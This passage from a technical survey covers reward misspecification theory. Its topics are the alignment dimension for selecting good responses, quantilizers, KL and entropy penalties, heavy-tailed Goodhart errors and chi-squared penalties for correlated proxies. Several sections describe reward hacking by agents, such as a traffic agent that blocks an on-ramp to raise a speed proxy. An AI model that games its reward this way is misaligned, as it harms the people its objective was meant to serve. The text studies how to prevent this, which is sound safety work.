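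In their model, every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), as when a program passes or fails a test. A reference policy, such as an existing language model, gives a good response to each question with probability at least γ. The training data consists of m questions with k sampled responses each, labelled good or bad. The agent then sees a new question with k unlabelled responses and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, 19 responses are enough to keep the chance that none is good below ε/2.

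The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the usual measure for prediction, is the size of the largest set of question-response pairs to which the reward functions in R can assign every possible pattern of labels. Selection can be much easier than predicting every label, so Hanneke and colleagues define a different measure, the alignment dimension. It is the largest d for which R shatters some set of d triples, each made up of a question and two responses to it, or infinite if there is no largest d. R shatters a set of triples if, for every way of choosing one response from each, some reward function in R makes all the chosen responses good and all the others bad.

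For example, take two questions, each with a short and a long response, and the following four reward functions:

| Reward function | Question 1, short | Question 1, long | Question 2, short | Question 2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_SS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r_SL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r_LS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r_LL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every combination of preferences occurs in the class, so it shatters both triples and its alignment dimension is 2. The agent learns nothing about question 2 from labels for question 1. If only r_SS and r_LL are in the class, the dimension is 1, and labels for either question determine the preferences on both.

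Hanneke and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to select good responses if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. To see why an infinite dimension rules this out, suppose that R shatters at least 4mk² triples and that the true preferences are random. The training data contains mk responses, so it reveals at most mk preferences. With probability at least 3/4, all k responses to a new question come from triples that the data doesn't cover, and any choice among them is wrong half the time. The average error is therefore at least 3/8. If the dimension is infinite, R shatters enough triples for every m, so this bound holds however much training data the agent has.

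When the dimension is finite, the agent can hold a tournament:

1. From each training question, pick two of the labelled responses at random. Discard the pair if both are good or both are bad.
2. Use the remaining pairs to train a comparator that predicts which of two responses is the good one.
3. For a new question, compare every pair of its k responses and give the predicted winner a point.
4. Choose a response with the most points.

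Suppose the comparator is right about every pair with one good and one bad response. If there are B bad responses, each good one beats all of them and scores at least B. Each bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it scores at most B − 1. With 4 good responses out of 19, the good ones score at least 15 and the bad ones at most 14. The comparator's predictions about two good responses or two bad ones don't matter, which is why the relevant dimension can be so small.

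The 19 responses form 171 pairs, and a mistake on any of them could spoil the result. The comparator therefore needs a much lower error rate than the agent, about ε/k². Up to logarithmic factors, about (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) training questions are enough, where d is the alignment dimension. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether this number is optimal. They also leave open the most common case in practice, where people only say which of two responses they prefer.

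### Why pessimism can fail

A simpler approach would be to find a reward function that fits the labels and then choose the response it rates highest. Hanneke and colleagues give a class for which this fails although the alignment dimension is zero. Every question has a standard response, which is always good, and a bold one, which may be good or bad independently of the other questions. The VC dimension is infinite because the labels of the bold responses can form any pattern. A reward function that fits the training labels may wrongly rate the bold response to a new question as good and the standard one as no better. The agent can avoid this error by choosing the standard response whenever the sample includes it. Otherwise, the sample contains only the bold response, which must be good if any response in the sample is.

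Pessimism also works in this class. A pessimistic agent counts a response as good only if it is good under every reward function that fits the evidence. The evidence includes the labels and the assumption that at least one of the sampled responses is good.

A small change to the class makes pessimism fail. Suppose the roles are reversed at one unknown question, so the bold response is always good there and the standard one may be bad. The VC dimension is still infinite, but the alignment dimension is 1. The class shatters one triple because any question might be the exception, but it can't shatter two because no reward function in the class has two exceptions.

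For any new question, some reward function consistent with the training data rejects the standard response, since this question could be the exception, and another rejects the bold one. A pessimistic agent therefore rates both responses as bad and has no basis for choosing. An agent that picks the standard response to every new question is wrong about at most one question. This mistake adds little expected error, because the exceptional question is either rare or probably in the training data. When each of the m training questions shows both responses, the expected error is at most p(1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of the exceptional question. For m = 100, this is at most about 0.4%.

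In a third example, the responses to each question are numbered, and all those up to an unknown cutoff are good. The cutoffs for different questions are unrelated. A pessimistic agent picks the lowest-numbered response in the sample, which is good if any of them is. A yes-or-no reward function learned from the training data does badly because the data gives no information about the cutoff for a new question. If the sample contains only the two responses on either side of the true cutoff, the learned function usually rates them the same, and the agent picks the bad one about half the time. Reward models that produce a numerical score can avoid this problem, since the score could fall as the response's number rises. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such scores are enough for every class with a finite alignment dimension.

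### Misspecification and coverage

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function is in R. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it is not. The agent has N noisy numerical ratings of a reference policy's responses. It fits a reward function in R to these ratings and chooses a policy without gathering more data.

Up to constant factors, the worst-case regret of any method is at least

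√(C · ε_mis) + R_max √(C log|R|/N).

- ε_mis is the misspecification error. It is the smallest mean squared difference between the true reward function and any member of R, averaged over the responses that the reference policy gives.
- R_max is the largest possible size of a rating.
- C is the coverage coefficient. For each question, take the rarest response that some reward function in R ranks first, and divide 1 by the probability that the reference policy gives it. C is the average of this number over questions.

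The first term remains however much data the agent has. Suppose that the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0 in 99% of cases and a risky one in 1%. The risky response earns 0.1 for a random half of the questions and −0.1 for the rest, but R contains only the function that is zero everywhere. Then ε_mis is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 and C is 100, so √(C · ε_mis) is 0.1. If there are so many questions that every future one is new, the agent can't predict which risky responses will earn 0.1. The best policy earns 0.05 on average and the agent earns 0, so its regret is 0.05. ε_mis is small despite this regret because the reference policy rarely gives the risky response.

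The second term comes from noise in the ratings and shrinks as the agent gets more of them. Suppose now that there are n questions and R contains a reward function for each of the 2^n ways of deciding which risky responses are good. Each risky response gets about N/(nC) ratings. If its average reward is R_max √(nC/N) above or below that of the safe one, these ratings often make the worse response look better. Since n = log₂|R|, this gap gives the second term. With R_max = 1, C = 100 and a million reward functions, the term is about 0.12 for 100,000 ratings and 0.04 for a million.

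Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for an agent that fits the ratings by least squares and picks the response with the highest fitted rating. If the mean squared error of the fitted differences between responses is γ², the regret is at most 2γ√(C − 1). The square root of C appears because a response with probability 1/C can have an error of √C · γ while adding only γ² to the mean squared error.

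Pessimism is useful here, although it fails in the selection problem. A pessimistic agent can choose the policy with the highest estimated value after subtracting γ√(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the average of 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy gives π's response. Its regret bound then depends only on how well the reference policy covers the optimal policy. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the first response is best, and R contains reward functions favouring each response. The regret bound is 2γ for the pessimistic agent and about 63γ for the agent that isn't pessimistic. However, the pessimistic agent must know γ and the reference policy's probabilities.

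Misspecification is also harmless if it shifts the rewards of all responses to a question by the same amount and the agent fits differences between ratings. For example, raters may give higher scores to every response to a question because the topic is pleasant, which doesn't change which response is best. Suppose the true rewards of two responses are 0.9 and 0.8, and R contains one reward function with values 0.1 and 0 and another with values 0.8 and 0.9. Least squares on the ratings selects the second function because its values are closer, but that function ranks the responses in the wrong order. If the agent instead fits the difference between the two ratings, it selects the first function and chooses the correct response. Lee and colleagues prove that the error bound for fitting differences has no ε_mis term if R is wrong only by such a shift. The first term of the lower bound therefore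 matters only when the error varies between responses to the same question.

In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that fitting the ratings themselves gave lower regret than fitting differences when R was correct and the data contained few informative pairs. They also trained both methods on language model responses to 800 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 it reduced regret by between 10% and 24%. Extra responses to the same prompts can't fully replace new prompts, because part of the error bound for finite classes shrinks only with the number of prompts.

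### How the measures compare

The table applies the measures to five of the classes discussed so far. The eluder dimension treats each question-response pair as an option.

| Reward class | log₂ of its size | VC dimension | Eluder dimension | Alignment dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and lenient reward functions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard response always good, bold ones arbitrary | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 |
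| The same, with one unknown exception | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| One good option among all numbers from 0 to 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Weighted sums of d features | infinite | not defined | about d | not defined |

For yes-or-no rewards, the alignment dimension is at most the VC dimension, because a class that shatters d triples can give every pattern of labels to the d second responses in those triples. The VC dimension is at most log₂|R|, because d pairs have 2^d label patterns and each requires a different reward function. The VC dimension is also at most the eluder dimension, since no label in a shattered set can be predicted from the others. A finite class is therefore always learnable for selection, but it may be very hard to search by trial and error. In the earlier search among 1,001 options, log₂|R| is only about 10, but the agent has to try about half of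 the options on average.

The class with one good option among infinitely many shows how much the kind of feedback matters. Any agent that searches by itself fails on this class, but a single expert demonstration removes the need to search by revealing the good option. An agent can also avoid the search by learning to pick the good option from a reference policy's samples, provided that the policy produces it with probability at least γ.

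## Staying close to a trusted policy as a worst-case guarantee

A reward function, whether learned from feedback or written by hand, can be roughly right and still give a few actions far too much reward. An agent that maximises this proxy reward tends to find those actions. The pessimistic agents of the previous section avoid them by estimating where their data is thin. A designer without such an estimate can instead keep the agent close to a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a competent person. Some familiar ways of doing this are optimal in the worst case over particular classes of reward functions.

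### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such rule, the quantilizer, while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking actions by their proxy reward and picking at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution π0. If a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the 100 plans with the highest proxy reward, each with probability 1/100. Setting q = 1 gives pure imitation, and a very small q gives nearly the best plan, by proxy reward, that the person might choose.

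Let C(a) be the amount by which the proxy overrates action a. The designer doesn't know C, but assumes that it is never negative and that its expected value under π0 is at most c. The quantilizer's distribution Q gives no action more than 1/q times its probability under π0, so

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ (π0(a)/q)C(a) ≤ c/q.

For q = 0.1 and c = 0.001, the expected cost is at most 0.01. If the only hidden cost is a market crash with cost 1, and the person would cause a crash in 0.1% of cases, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1% of cases. It reaches 1% if the plan that crashes the market has the highest proxy reward, in which case an agent that maximises the proxy would choose that plan every time.

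Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among policies with this guarantee. For any policy π, the worst cost function puts all the cost on the action with the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a), so the worst-case expected cost is c times that ratio. To keep it at or below c/q, a policy must give no action more than 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward within this limit because it gives the top-ranked action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

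For a suitable q, the quantilizer is also the maximin policy for the class of all true reward functions r − C, where r is the proxy. The best q maximises E_Q[r] − c/q. Suppose the proxy rewards of the person's plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2. With c = 0.001, the best q is √(2c), or about 0.045, and the guaranteed value is 0.955, compared with 0.499 for imitation. If c is 0.5 or more, imitation has the best guarantee.

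### When the proxy can also underrate actions

The proof assumes that the proxy never gives an action too little reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this assumption. Suppose that the true reward exceeds the proxy by at most b for any action, and that on average under π0 it falls short by at most c. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is then

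E_Q[r] − c/q − b(1/q − 1).

With q = 0.1, c = 0.001 and b = 1, the possible loss rises from 0.01 to 9.01. The loss reaches 9.01 if the top-ranked 10% of the person's actions each have a hidden cost of 9.01 and the other 90% each have a hidden benefit of 1. The average hidden cost is still 0.001, but the quantilizer picks only from the harmful 10%.

If b has no limit, any policy that differs from π0 can lose an unlimited amount, so only imitating π0 has a guarantee. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, Carey finds that the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating π0, never from a quantilizer in between. The case for quantilizers therefore depends on the proxy's errors being mostly overestimates.

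Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for moving right. Agents that maximised the proxy did badly on all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at making a robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal distribution. The pinball data had 380 demonstrations, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 had only 38 to train on.

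### Objections to quantilizers

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of T steps separately can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under π0. With q = 0.1 and three steps, this factor is 1,000, so a harm that requires three particular actions and has a one in 1,000 chance under π0 can become certain.

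The agent can instead quantilize once, over whole plans, which brings the factor back to 1/q but gains much less proxy reward. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, whose proxy rewards are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking from the top 10% at every step raises the total by about 175 on average, while picking from the top 10% of whole plans raises it by about 18. The constant c must also now bound the expected cost of a whole plan. If the person's expected cost is 0.001 per step, c is 0.1 and the bound c/q is 1.

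*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different method for agents that act indefinitely. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a large negative reward, −L, as possible. Once it has received high rewards for some time, it avoids novel schemes that could plausibly lead to −L. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's total regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple program can recognise an event, the agent's own policy does not cause that event before a mentor has. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't cover harms that are too complex for such a program to recognise, or harms that a mentor has already caused.

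A good trusted distribution may also be hard to find. In practice, π0 is likely to be a model of human behaviour. If the model takes a harmful action ten times as often as people do, the bound on the agent's expected cost can be ten times as high. Even an accurate model can leave little room for improvement. If a person gives the same answer 95% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer can give a different answer at most half the time. Combining the behaviour of several people adds variety, but c then has to cover the costs of everyone's mistakes.

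The guarantee is also weak against harms that are common under π0. If 5% of a sales team's actions mislead customers and they bring in the most money, a 0.1-quantilizer misleads customers half the time. One reply is that designers can see common harms in the data and add them to the proxy, whereas they may never think of the rare ones. Carey similarly argues that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it. These replies are convincing only for harms that people recognise. If nobody notices that a common practice is harmful, the demonstrations will include it and nobody will add it to the proxy.

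Quantilizers have an advantage over agents that seek only a good enough result. MIRI notes that an agent seeking a good enough result might get it by building a maximiser. If a person would build a maximiser in one case in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one in 1,000.

### Kullback–Leibler penalties

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a). A more common method subtracts a penalty based on the average logarithm of this ratio, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

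KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)).

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Developers often use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well under a reward function fitted to people's judgements. The reference policy is the model before this training.

For a single choice, the penalised reward is the same as a worst-case value:

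E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0) = min over r′ ∈ R of E_π[r′], where R = {r′ : E_π0[exp(r − r′)] ≤ 1}.

To prove this, let Δ = r − r′ be the error in the proxy. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

E_π[Δ] − KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π0 e^Δ/π)] ≤ log E_π0[e^Δ] ≤ 0.

No reward function in the class can therefore lower the policy's value by more than the divergence. The error Δ(a) = log(π(a)/π0(a)) lowers it by exactly that amount, and it is allowed because the average of π(a)/π0(a) under π0 is 1. (If π never takes some action, the worst case is a limit in which r′ for that action grows without bound.)

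*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this class for MDPs, where the constraint applies in every state. Multiplying the penalty by 1/β changes the constraint to E_π0[exp(βΔ)] ≤ 1.

For example, suppose π0 picks X 90% of the time and Y otherwise, and the proxy reward is 0 for X and 1 for Y. With β = 1, the best penalised policy multiplies each reference probability by e^r and rescales, so it picks Y 23% of the time. Its penalised value is 0.16. In the worst case, Y's true reward is 0.84 lower than the proxy and X's is 0.16 higher, so both options earn 0.16 and the agent can't gain by changing how often it picks each one.

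This guarantee is about value, but the agent's regret can still be large. If the proxy is correct, always picking Y earns 1 and the penalised policy earns 0.23, so the penalised policy's regret is 0.77.

The class also leaves out the errors that quantilizers guard against. A reward function in the class can be lower than the proxy for one action only if it is higher for another, because otherwise the average of e^Δ would be above 1. To allow for a proxy that only overrates actions, one can raise the limit on this average from 1 to exp(βε), which lowers the guaranteed value by ε.

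Even then, the KL class limits errors on rare actions much more strictly than the quantilizer's class does. Take β = 1 and ε = 0.1, and suppose only one action is overrated. If its reference probability is one in 1,000, the KL class allows an error of up to 4.7, while the quantilizer's class with c = 0.1 allows up to 100. If its probability is one in a million, the limits are 11.6 and 100,000. The allowed error grows in proportion to the inverse of the action's reference probability in the quantilizer's class, but only with the logarithm of that inverse in the KL class.

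### Entropy bonuses and other penalties

Some agents receive a bonus for randomising, equal to the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a). If 1 replaces π0(a) in the proof above, it shows that E_π[r] + H(π) is the worst-case value over all r′ with

Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a multi-step version of this guarantee. This version limits reward errors only on average over the states the agent visits, so they can be large in a few states if they are small elsewhere.

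Read literally, the guarantee for a single choice covers only increases in reward, as Brekelmans and colleagues point out. Every term in the sum is positive, so each must be at most 1, which means r′ can't be lower than r for any action. With more than one action, the class doesn't even contain the proxy itself.

They resolve this by replacing the bonus with a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy. For n actions, the two objectives differ only by the constant log n, so the best policy is the same. The entropy class consists of the reward functions in the KL class with log n added to every reward. Adding this constant changes the guaranteed value but not the regret of any policy.

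Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the equivalence from entropy to general penalties on the policy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, start from the class of errors instead and derive the penalty from it. The penalty is the largest value of E_π[Δ] over all errors Δ in the class, called the support function of the class.

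Suppose there are two actions, and the errors in their proxy rewards form a vector with a Euclidean length of at most 1. The penalty is the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities, which is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a fair coin toss, so the agent has a reason to randomise. If instead each reward can be too high by up to 1, independently of the other, the penalty is 1 for every policy, so the agent should maximise the proxy.

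A penalty can also depend on which states the agent visits. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bonus for spreading visits across states protects against errors that depend on where the agent spends its time, whereas a bonus for randomising actions protects mainly against errors within each state. In one experiment, an obstacle blocked the best route in a manipulation task. The agent with the state bonus often got around it because it had learned several routes.

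They also prove that no such bonus can exactly equal a worst case over uncertain transitions. If all rewards are zero, the worst-case value is zero whatever the transitions are, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

### Which errors each rule covers

Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for the state bonus, a stronger penalty covers more reward functions. With two states and an error allowance of ε = 0.5, a proxy that is wrong in only one state can overestimate the reward there by up to 0.57 under a penalty of strength 0.1, and by up to 0.83 under a penalty of strength 1. The allowed overestimate approaches 1 as the strength grows, because only the average error over the two states matters in that limit, and it approaches 0.5 as the strength falls to zero, as if each state's error were limited separately.

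The KL penalty works the same way, with averages taken under π0. The table lists the classes for a single choice, where Δ is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

| Rule | Errors covered | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | Δ ≤ ε for every action | max r − ε |
| q-quantilizer | Δ ≥ 0 and E_π0[Δ] ≤ c | E_Q[r] − c/q |
| KL penalty of strength 1/β | E_π0[exp(βΔ)] ≤ exp(βε) | E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0)/β − ε |
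| Entropy bonus of strength 1/β | Σ exp(βΔ) ≤ 1 | E_π[r] + H(π)/β |
| Copy the reference policy | E_π0[Δ] ≤ ε | E_π0[r] − ε |

A designer who chooses a penalty therefore also implicitly chooses a reward class. For example, a chi-squared penalty suits proxies that correlate with the true reward.

### Whether real errors lie in the class

A common error is to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature of this kind. In one of its examples, training with a KL penalty lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

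For example, suppose π0 gives a plain answer half the time and a flashy one the other half. People would accept the plain answer 90% of the time and the flashy one 50%. The learned reward is the average of this acceptance rate and a flashiness score, which is 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the flashy one, so the learned rewards are 0.45 and 0.75. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the agent gives the flashy answer 95% of the time, and the acceptance rate falls from 70% to 52%. The true reward function is in the KL class only if ε is at least 0.18. The guarantee then holds, but the guaranteed value is 0.50, which is less than the 0.70 that π0 already achieves.

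Rare but extreme errors in the proxy reward are harder to guard against. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls quickly as their size increases, from heavy-tailed ones. They prove that when errors are light-tailed, the best policy under a weak enough KL penalty achieves arbitrarily high true reward. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy.

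Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than M is 1/M² for every M above 1. An error above 10,000 then has probability one in 100 million under π0. A policy that chooses such answers 1% of the time and otherwise follows π0 raises the average proxy reward by at least 100, but its KL divergence from π0 is only about 0.13. If it instead chooses answers with errors above 100 million one time in 10,000, the gain is at least 10,000 and the divergence is about 0.003. For any fixed penalty strength, some policy of this kind gains more proxy reward than the penalty takes away. If the probability instead falls as e^(−M), choosing answers with errors above M with probability p raises the average proxy reward by about pM but also adds nearly pM to the divergence, so a penalty of strength 2 is enough to outweigh the gain.

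The heavy-tailed errors in this example are outside every KL class, because the average of exp(βΔ) is infinite for any positive β. They are inside a quantilizer's class if they are never negative, because their average is at most 2. In that case, the expected error under a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 20.

Designers can't easily check either condition by sampling from the reference policy. An error of 10,000 with a probability of one in ten million adds 0.001 to the average error, but a million samples have about a 90% chance of not including it. Kwa and colleagues instead used an optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications, so future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

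## Reward functions that correlate with a known proxy

The penalties in the previous section protect against errors that are limited in size or rare under a trusted policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead assume that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. They argue that designers choose proxies by imagining typical behaviour and picking something that tracks their goal under it.

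In one simulation, an agent controls a few cars among human drivers on a motorway. The true reward is high when commutes are short, and the proxy is average speed. Ordinary drivers have shorter commutes when traffic moves faster, so the proxy is reasonable. But an agent that maximises average speed blocks an on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

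### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Let μ₀ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, scaled so that its entries add up to one, and let E₀ denote an average under μ₀. Subtract from the proxy its average under μ₀, divide by its standard deviation, and call the result x. Let y be the true reward standardised in the same way. The correlation between them is

ρ = E₀[xy],

and the reward class consists of all reward functions that have this correlation with the proxy, for some positive ρ.

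Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true value than the reference policy. The condition ρ > 0 excludes the negative of the true reward, which would also lower the true value if maximised but which nobody would call a proxy. The definition lets the proxy be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, unlike a class that limits the error in every state.

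In a one-step version of the motorway example, the agent can drive slowly, drive fast or block the ramp. The reference policy chooses these options 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy is 0.53, but an agent that maximises the proxy always blocks the ramp and gets a true reward of −2, compared with an average of 0.45 for the reference policy.

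Exactly one other reward function has the same correlation, average and standard deviation. It assigns 0.27 to driving slowly, 0.46 to driving fast and 4.64 to blocking the ramp. The correlation therefore does not determine whether blocking the ramp is terrible or excellent, because the reference policy so rarely does it.

### The chi-squared penalty

Let w = μ/μ₀ be the ratio of the agent's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence between them is

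χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²].

χ² is zero if the two are identical. In a one-step problem, a policy that always picks an option with reference probability q has χ² = 1/q − 1, which is 49 for blocking the ramp (q = 0.02).

Let g be the proxy gain, meaning the average of x under the agent's policy. Since x averages zero under the reference policy, g measures how many standard deviations of proxy reward the agent has gained. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true value rises by at least

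(g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ

standard deviations of the true reward. To see why, consider x − ρy. Under μ₀ it has average zero and variance 1 − ρ². Its average under the agent's policy is E₀[(w − 1)(x − ρy)], which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

They therefore recommend maximising the proxy value minus σ√(1 − ρ²)·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The penalty grows as the correlation ρ weakens.

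The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the usual KL penalty on actions when the agent does something the reference policy rarely does. If an agent chooses an option 1% of the time and the reference policy chooses it one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.08, but χ² is about 100.

The penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state as well as how they act there. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the distribution of actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give a general lower bound on the improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

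In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was based on the patient's health. The reference policy scored −73 (in thousands), and maximising the proxy without a penalty scored −599. The best KL penalty on actions scored −73, the same as the reference policy, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty scored −48. The advantage was smaller for a chatbot, where the scores were 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty, against 16.4 for the reference policy. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on state occupancy did slightly better than any chi-squared penalty.

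### Optimising against the worst reward function

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) compute the worst case over the class exactly and look for the maximin policy. They fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under μ₀, which does not change the best policy. The improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is then the mean of y under the agent's policy, which equals E₀[(w − 1)y].

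The worst case follows from splitting both factors into a part along the proxy and a part orthogonal to it:

1. Write y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·u, where u has average 0 and standard deviation 1 under μ₀ and is uncorrelated with x.
2. Write w − 1 = gx + v, where v is uncorrelated with x. The coefficient is g because E₀[(w − 1)x] = g.
3. The two parts of w − 1 are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up: χ² = g² + E₀[v²].
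4. The part of y along the proxy contributes ρg to the improvement. The other part contributes √(1 − ρ²)·E₀[vu], which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at least −√(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

The guaranteed improvement is therefore

ρg − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

No larger guarantee is possible, because the class contains the reward function for which u points in the opposite direction to v. This reward function penalises whatever the agent does more often than the reference policy does, except where the proxy gain accounts for the change.

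The bound is positive only if g is positive and χ² is below g²/(1 − ρ²). Step 3 shows that χ² is never below g². With ρ = 0.5 and a proxy gain of 1, χ² must therefore be between 1 and 1.33 for the bound to be positive. If χ² is 1.2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5 − 0.87 × √0.2, or about 0.11. With g = 2 and χ² = 8, the bound is 1 − 0.87 × 2, or about −0.73, so the larger proxy gain comes with a possible loss. If ρ were 0.9, the guaranteed improvement for the same g and χ² would be about 0.93.

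The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive under the same condition, so both bounds guarantee an improvement in the same cases. But they differ in size, and the older bound gives 0.10 and −0.90 for the two policies with ρ = 0.5.

Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the reference policy and another policy halves both g and √χ², so it halves the guaranteed change. Mixing in the reference policy can therefore limit a loss but cannot make a negative bound positive. To get a positive bound, the agent has to change its behaviour in a different direction.

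In a one-step problem with a single state, a good direction exists whenever the proxy isn't constant. The agent multiplies each reference probability by 1 + αx for some small α. Then w − 1 equals αx, the second term of the bound is zero, and the policy improves by ρα under every reward function in the class. In the motorway example, the largest possible α gives a policy that drives fast 92% of the time and blocks the ramp 8% of the time.

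| Policy | Proxy gain g | χ² | Guaranteed improvement | Improvement under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always drive fast | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Fast 92%, block the ramp 8% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always block the ramp | 2.73 | 49 | −4.04 | −4.04 |

The maximin policy is the 92–8 mixture, which blocks the ramp four times as often as the reference policy because blocking is very valuable under the other reward function in the class. A person who knows how a blocked ramp affects commutes would always drive fast, but the correlation doesn't include that information. In problems with several steps, the transitions may also make the required occupancy measure unattainable, so a positive guarantee may not exist.

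If g is positive, the bound rises with ρ, so the designer needs only a lower limit on the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of state-action pairs for which someone supplies the true reward. Suppose 100 independent samples give an estimate of 0.5, with a standard 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.63. The guaranteed improvement is 0.11 if the correlation is 0.5, but a loss of 0.08 is possible if it is 0.34. The designer would need about 290 samples with the same estimate to keep the guaranteed improvement positive at the lower end of the interval.

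### Where the reference policy never goes

If μ₀ is zero for some state-action pair, the reward there doesn't affect the correlation, the average or the standard deviation, so the class contains reward functions in which that reward is arbitrarily low. Any policy that visits such a pair, however rarely, has an infinite χ² and no guarantee, and both theorems exclude it.

In practice, an agent learns the ratio w by training a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original implementation of the chi-squared penalty barely learned. In the traffic simulation, its loss stayed near 1.4, about the value for a network that cannot distinguish the policies. Training it longer reduced the loss to below 0.2 and cut the share of time the resulting policy spent in situations the reference policy apparently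 never reached from about 0.04% to 0.02%. Liu and colleagues' maximin method reduced that share to zero.

The reported worst-case returns exclude such visits, since even a tiny share of them would make the worst case infinite. The returns therefore reflect only the part of the policy's behaviour that the correlation covers.

### Rewards that are linear in known features

The unrestricted class includes many implausible reward functions. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as in apprenticeship learning. The weights are unknown but non-negative. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

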